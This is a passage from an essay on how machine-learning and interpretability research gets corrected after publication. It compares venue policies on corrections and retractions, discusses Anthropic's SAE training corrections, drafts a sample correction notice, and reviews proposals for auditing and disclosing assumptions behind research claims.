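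The Anthology reserves retraction for irreparable errors that drastically affect the findings. Staff then mark every page of the paper "RETRACTED", strike out the title and abstract on its web page, and remove it from the author's list of publications. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the Anthology's director described an early version of this policy as a balance between publicizing retractions and not "unduly punishing authors for their honesty".

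The journal TMLR treats the published version of a paper as final, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe later changes as exceptional. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors who want to make a change have to tell the editors-in-chief what they would change and why they didn't do so earlier. The editors may ask the action editor who handled the original review whether the changes are correct and whether they call for a retraction or a separate publication instead. Any significant change goes into a section called "Post-Publication Changes" at the end of the paper, and the editors post a public comment about it.

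| Venue | Error that authors can repair | Findings no longer reliable | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | New version, with a comment on the changes | Withdrawal, with a public reason | All earlier versions |
| ACL Anthology | Erratum or revision | Retraction | The original PDF |
| TMLR | Approved changes, listed at the end of the paper | Retraction, with a notice | The full revision history |

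If NeurIPS has a written rule for correcting a published paper, it is hard to find. In 2024, NeurIPS told authors to keep changes in the final version to about 10% of the paper, but this applies before publication. Its integrity policy lets it share submissions and reviews with related organisations even after publication, which may help an investigation but doesn't show an author how to fix a wrong number. NeurIPS rules don't bind ICML or ICLR, so authors there should ask their own conference's organisers.

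Where no written rule applies, authors can still post a corrected version on arXiv and put a notice in the code repository, as OpenAI did for its neuron descriptions. The conference's copy stays unchanged, so anyone who downloads it will miss the correction. By custom, some mathematicians allow a few weeks to repair an error in a preprint and withdraw the paper if the repair takes longer. If only one theorem fails, they prefer to post a version without it.

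Publishers can also refuse to let authors correct their own work. *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020) describes authors who told IEEE, a large engineering publisher, about an error in their own paper. After six weeks, IEEE replied that it did not allow corrections within the published text. IEEE's rules may have changed since then.

### When a correction is enough

By default, TMLR follows the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. TMLR's own policy allows retraction when the findings are unreliable, "either because of misconduct or honest error".

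Other journals distinguish between correction and retraction in a similar way. The R Journal's policy, *Post-publication changes*, provides for a corrigendum (a correction of the authors' mistake) after an error in data analysis, and for retraction when major flaws invalidate the work. Under another journal's policy, *Post-publication updates*, editors retract an article when a major error invalidates its conclusions.

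By this standard, the effect on the conclusions matters more than the size of the coding mistake. The paper on sarcasm needs a correction, because its claim about the top-ranked latent is false but the steering result and a weaker version of the screening result still hold. If the whole paper argued that latent 4,812 is the model's main sarcasm detector, the same wrong layer number could justify a retraction. None of these policies gives a numerical threshold, so editors have to decide which claims are central.

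A paper's numbers can also be correct while its conclusion is too broad. In an earlier preprint, Haram Choi found that people disagree more about the meaning of sentences containing words such as "not" or "only". The preprint's dataset included only sentences on which exactly three of five annotators had agreed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) tested the claim on the full datasets those sentences came from. All seven comparisons showed slight differences in the opposite direction, each smaller than the minimum effect Choi had decided in advance would matter. Choi concluded that the original pattern probably holds only among the selected sentences. In such a case, a new paper is better than a retraction, provided the old paper links to it.

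### Corrections on a laboratory's own website

Much interpretability research appears first on blogs and company websites, where authors can correct a page at any time and in any form. Anthropic's interpretability team posts short notes this way and asks readers to treat them like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* introduced ghost gradients ("ghost grads"), a method for reviving dead latents. A dead latent has stopped activating, so ordinary training gives it no signal to recover. The method treats a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without activity. It then runs the SAE a second time with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that each one receives a signal. Training pushes them towards whatever the normal reconstruction missed. The team reported that this worked significantly better than its previous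 method.

A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug. For the first $K$ steps of training, the code had marked every latent as dead, so it had applied ghost grads to all of them. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse. Anthropic also narrowed its original claim, reporting that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models.

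The bug needed a correction even though it helped, because someone who had implemented the method from the January description would have written a different training procedure from the one Anthropic ran, perhaps with worse results. The note doesn't give the value of $K$ or the size of the change in loss, or identify which earlier results came from the faulty code, so other groups couldn't tell how much the bug mattered to them.

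In March, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements to SAE training no longer made a meaningful difference after other changes, including bug fixes. It now tells readers at the top of both the January and February notes that its views on ghost grads have changed, and directs them to the March update. In a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, the team explains that it uses neither ghost grads nor the older method because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training.

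The original notes remain online below the new line, so readers can still see what the team first claimed. But the line has no date, so someone checking a paper that used ghost grads in spring 2024 can't tell from the page whether the warning had been posted by then.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a more precise correction. The January 2025 instructions for training SAEs had given the wrong range for the random starting weights of the decoder. With $n$ as the number of dimensions in the input, the two ranges are

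$$\text{wrong: } \left(-\tfrac{1}{n},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \qquad \text{corrected: } \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

For a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B, the limit is about 0.0004 in the first version and 0.0208 in the corrected one. Anyone who followed the first version would have started with decoder weights 48 times too small. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder's starting weights would have been too small by the same factor, because the instructions compute them from the decoder's.

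Anthropic put both formulas in a note at the top of the instructions, so a reader can quickly compare them with her own code. The wording suggests that the mistake was in the write-up, not in Anthropic's training code, but the note doesn't confirm this. The note also has no date, so a researcher who implemented the instructions in early 2025 and didn't keep a copy would have to check her code to find out which version she used.

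### What to put in a notice

These cases show what a notice needs. It should describe the mistake precisely enough for readers to recognise it in their own code, give the old and new numbers, and state which conclusions stand. It should also have a date, name the person who found the error, and link to both versions. Naming the finder gives her some credit for the work. Here is a notice for the invented paper:

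> **Correction, 3 March 2026.** In versions 1.0 to 1.3 of our code, the screening script passed the output of layer 11 to an SAE trained on layer 12. Version 1.4 fixes this. The number of latents that respond to sarcasm falls from 62 to 40, and the AUC of the best latent falls from 0.91 to 0.84. Latent 4,812 ranks sixth instead of first, so we withdraw our claim that it responds most strongly to sarcasm. The steering experiments used the correct layer, so their results are unchanged. We recommend rerunning any analysis that used our function `get_layer` to read activations. Ana Ruiz found the error and sent us a short test that reproduces it, which we added to the repository. The original and corrected papers are available below.

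The request to users of `get_layer` may be the most useful sentence in the notice, because some of those users may never have read the paper. It is easy to leave out because it has nothing to do with the paper's own conclusions.

The notice belongs wherever people are likely to find the result, including the paper's page, the code repository and the SAE's download page. If the authors replace the faulty code, they should keep the old version under its own version number so that others can reproduce the original result and check how much the correction changed it.

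### Finding later work that relied on the result

Even a well-placed notice won't reach every copy. The ACL Anthology can't regenerate its full conference volumes, so these still contain only the original papers, and it can't control how search engines handle its corrections. References can also go out of date. For example, Lan and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' study of SAEs on random transformers under its original title, which made a broader claim than the current one.

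An arXiv reference can include the version number, so readers at least know which text the author relied on. Choi cites the earlier preprint this way.

To find affected work, the auditor or the authors can search for papers that cite the result and for code that reuses the faulty function. The correction each work needs depends on what it took from the paper. A survey that mentions 62 sarcasm latents needs the corrected number. A study that only steers with latent 4,812 may need no change. A project that copied `get_layer` should rerun its analysis even if it has nothing to do with sarcasm. Such projects are the hardest to find, because programmers often copy code without citing the paper it came from.

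A blanket warning cannot replace this sorting. A warning on every paper that used ROME, for example, would have cast doubt on many sound results, because the error barely changed the overall scores for single edits.

### Tracking claims and reviewing them continuously

Lan and colleagues want to make this tracing routine. They point out that replications, negative results and criticism often end up in chat servers and social-media threads, where other researchers can't easily find them. They propose a platform where anyone can attach such material to a published claim at any time. It would also record the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would automatically mark the claims that depend on it as very dubious and alert the people following them.

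A system that automatically updates claims when an experiment fails would need to record how each claim depends on its experiments. Suppose a claim rests on two experiments, each with an independent 80% chance of being sound. If the claim needs both, the chance that its support holds is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$, and falls to zero if one experiment fails. If either is enough, the chance is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 96\%$, and falls only to 80%. A system that records only which experiments a claim depends on would treat these cases alike. Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to weigh the evidence, with people checking the results, but someone still has to enter the right relationships.

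Lan and colleagues also want the community to develop auditing guidelines on the platform. One objection is that formal standards could discourage unusual methods. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of quality. Another objection is that a method that steers a model well needs no further audit, because practical success is enough evidence. They answer that someone first has to define what steering well means and test for it under realistic conditions.

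The greater difficulty is attracting the active users the platform needs. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not have them yet, but they hope to draw people in with public profiles that list each person's reviews, replications and small corrections. That would only work if employers and universities came to value such a record.

### A conference track for refutations

Under a 2025 proposal, machine-learning conferences would add a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that re-examine earlier work, including the critics' own. The track would draw on the conferences' existing prestige. Its proponents argue that better peer review is unlikely to solve the problem, because reviewers have too little incentive to do more and institutions are comfortable with the present system. Researchers whose papers are criticised could take part in the review to help keep it fair.

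The main advantage of a conference track for refutations is that a critic would get a publication for her work. The criticised authors know the experiments best but have an interest in the outcome, so editors could let them respond without giving them a vote. Annual deadlines would make the track slow, and a one-line correction to a formula doesn't need a paper. TMLR already accepts reproducibility studies all year, and can give a special certification to those that add something beyond verification. The original paper's page would also need to link to the refutation, or readers might never learn of it.

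### Mandatory disclosure of assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) proposes that researchers disclose the identification assumptions behind their causal claims before publication. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. For example, steering with a latent may show that its direction affects the output. To conclude that the latent is one of the model's own basic units, a researcher also has to assume that the SAE recovered the model's real features and that this one doesn't divide into smaller parts.

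Under the proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and what method supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, explain how to test each one, and discuss what would change if it did not hold. This could make later corrections easier, because readers could look up which conclusions depended on an assumption that new evidence undermines.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person coded the main texts of ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The ten papers were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. This adds almost nothing to the first result, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles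 and venues, and couldn't tell from those whether a paper had such a section.

The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully the assumptions were disclosed (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a performance score instead of stating assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They acknowledge that these counts are uncertain and argue that their case rests on the logical point that nobody can evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

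That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a mandatory section would work. Authors might paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu answer this objection by asking reviewers to reject empty statements, but reviewers would then have more to do, and the coders' disagreements suggest that they would often reach different verdicts. Lin and Liu also respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, saying that authors who make only descriptive claims would be exempt. Some authors might then avoid causal words while leaving readers with the same impression.

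Disclosure also wouldn't expose most of the coding errors that auditors find. The ROME paper could have listed every assumption behind its formula, and the released code would still have computed a different one.
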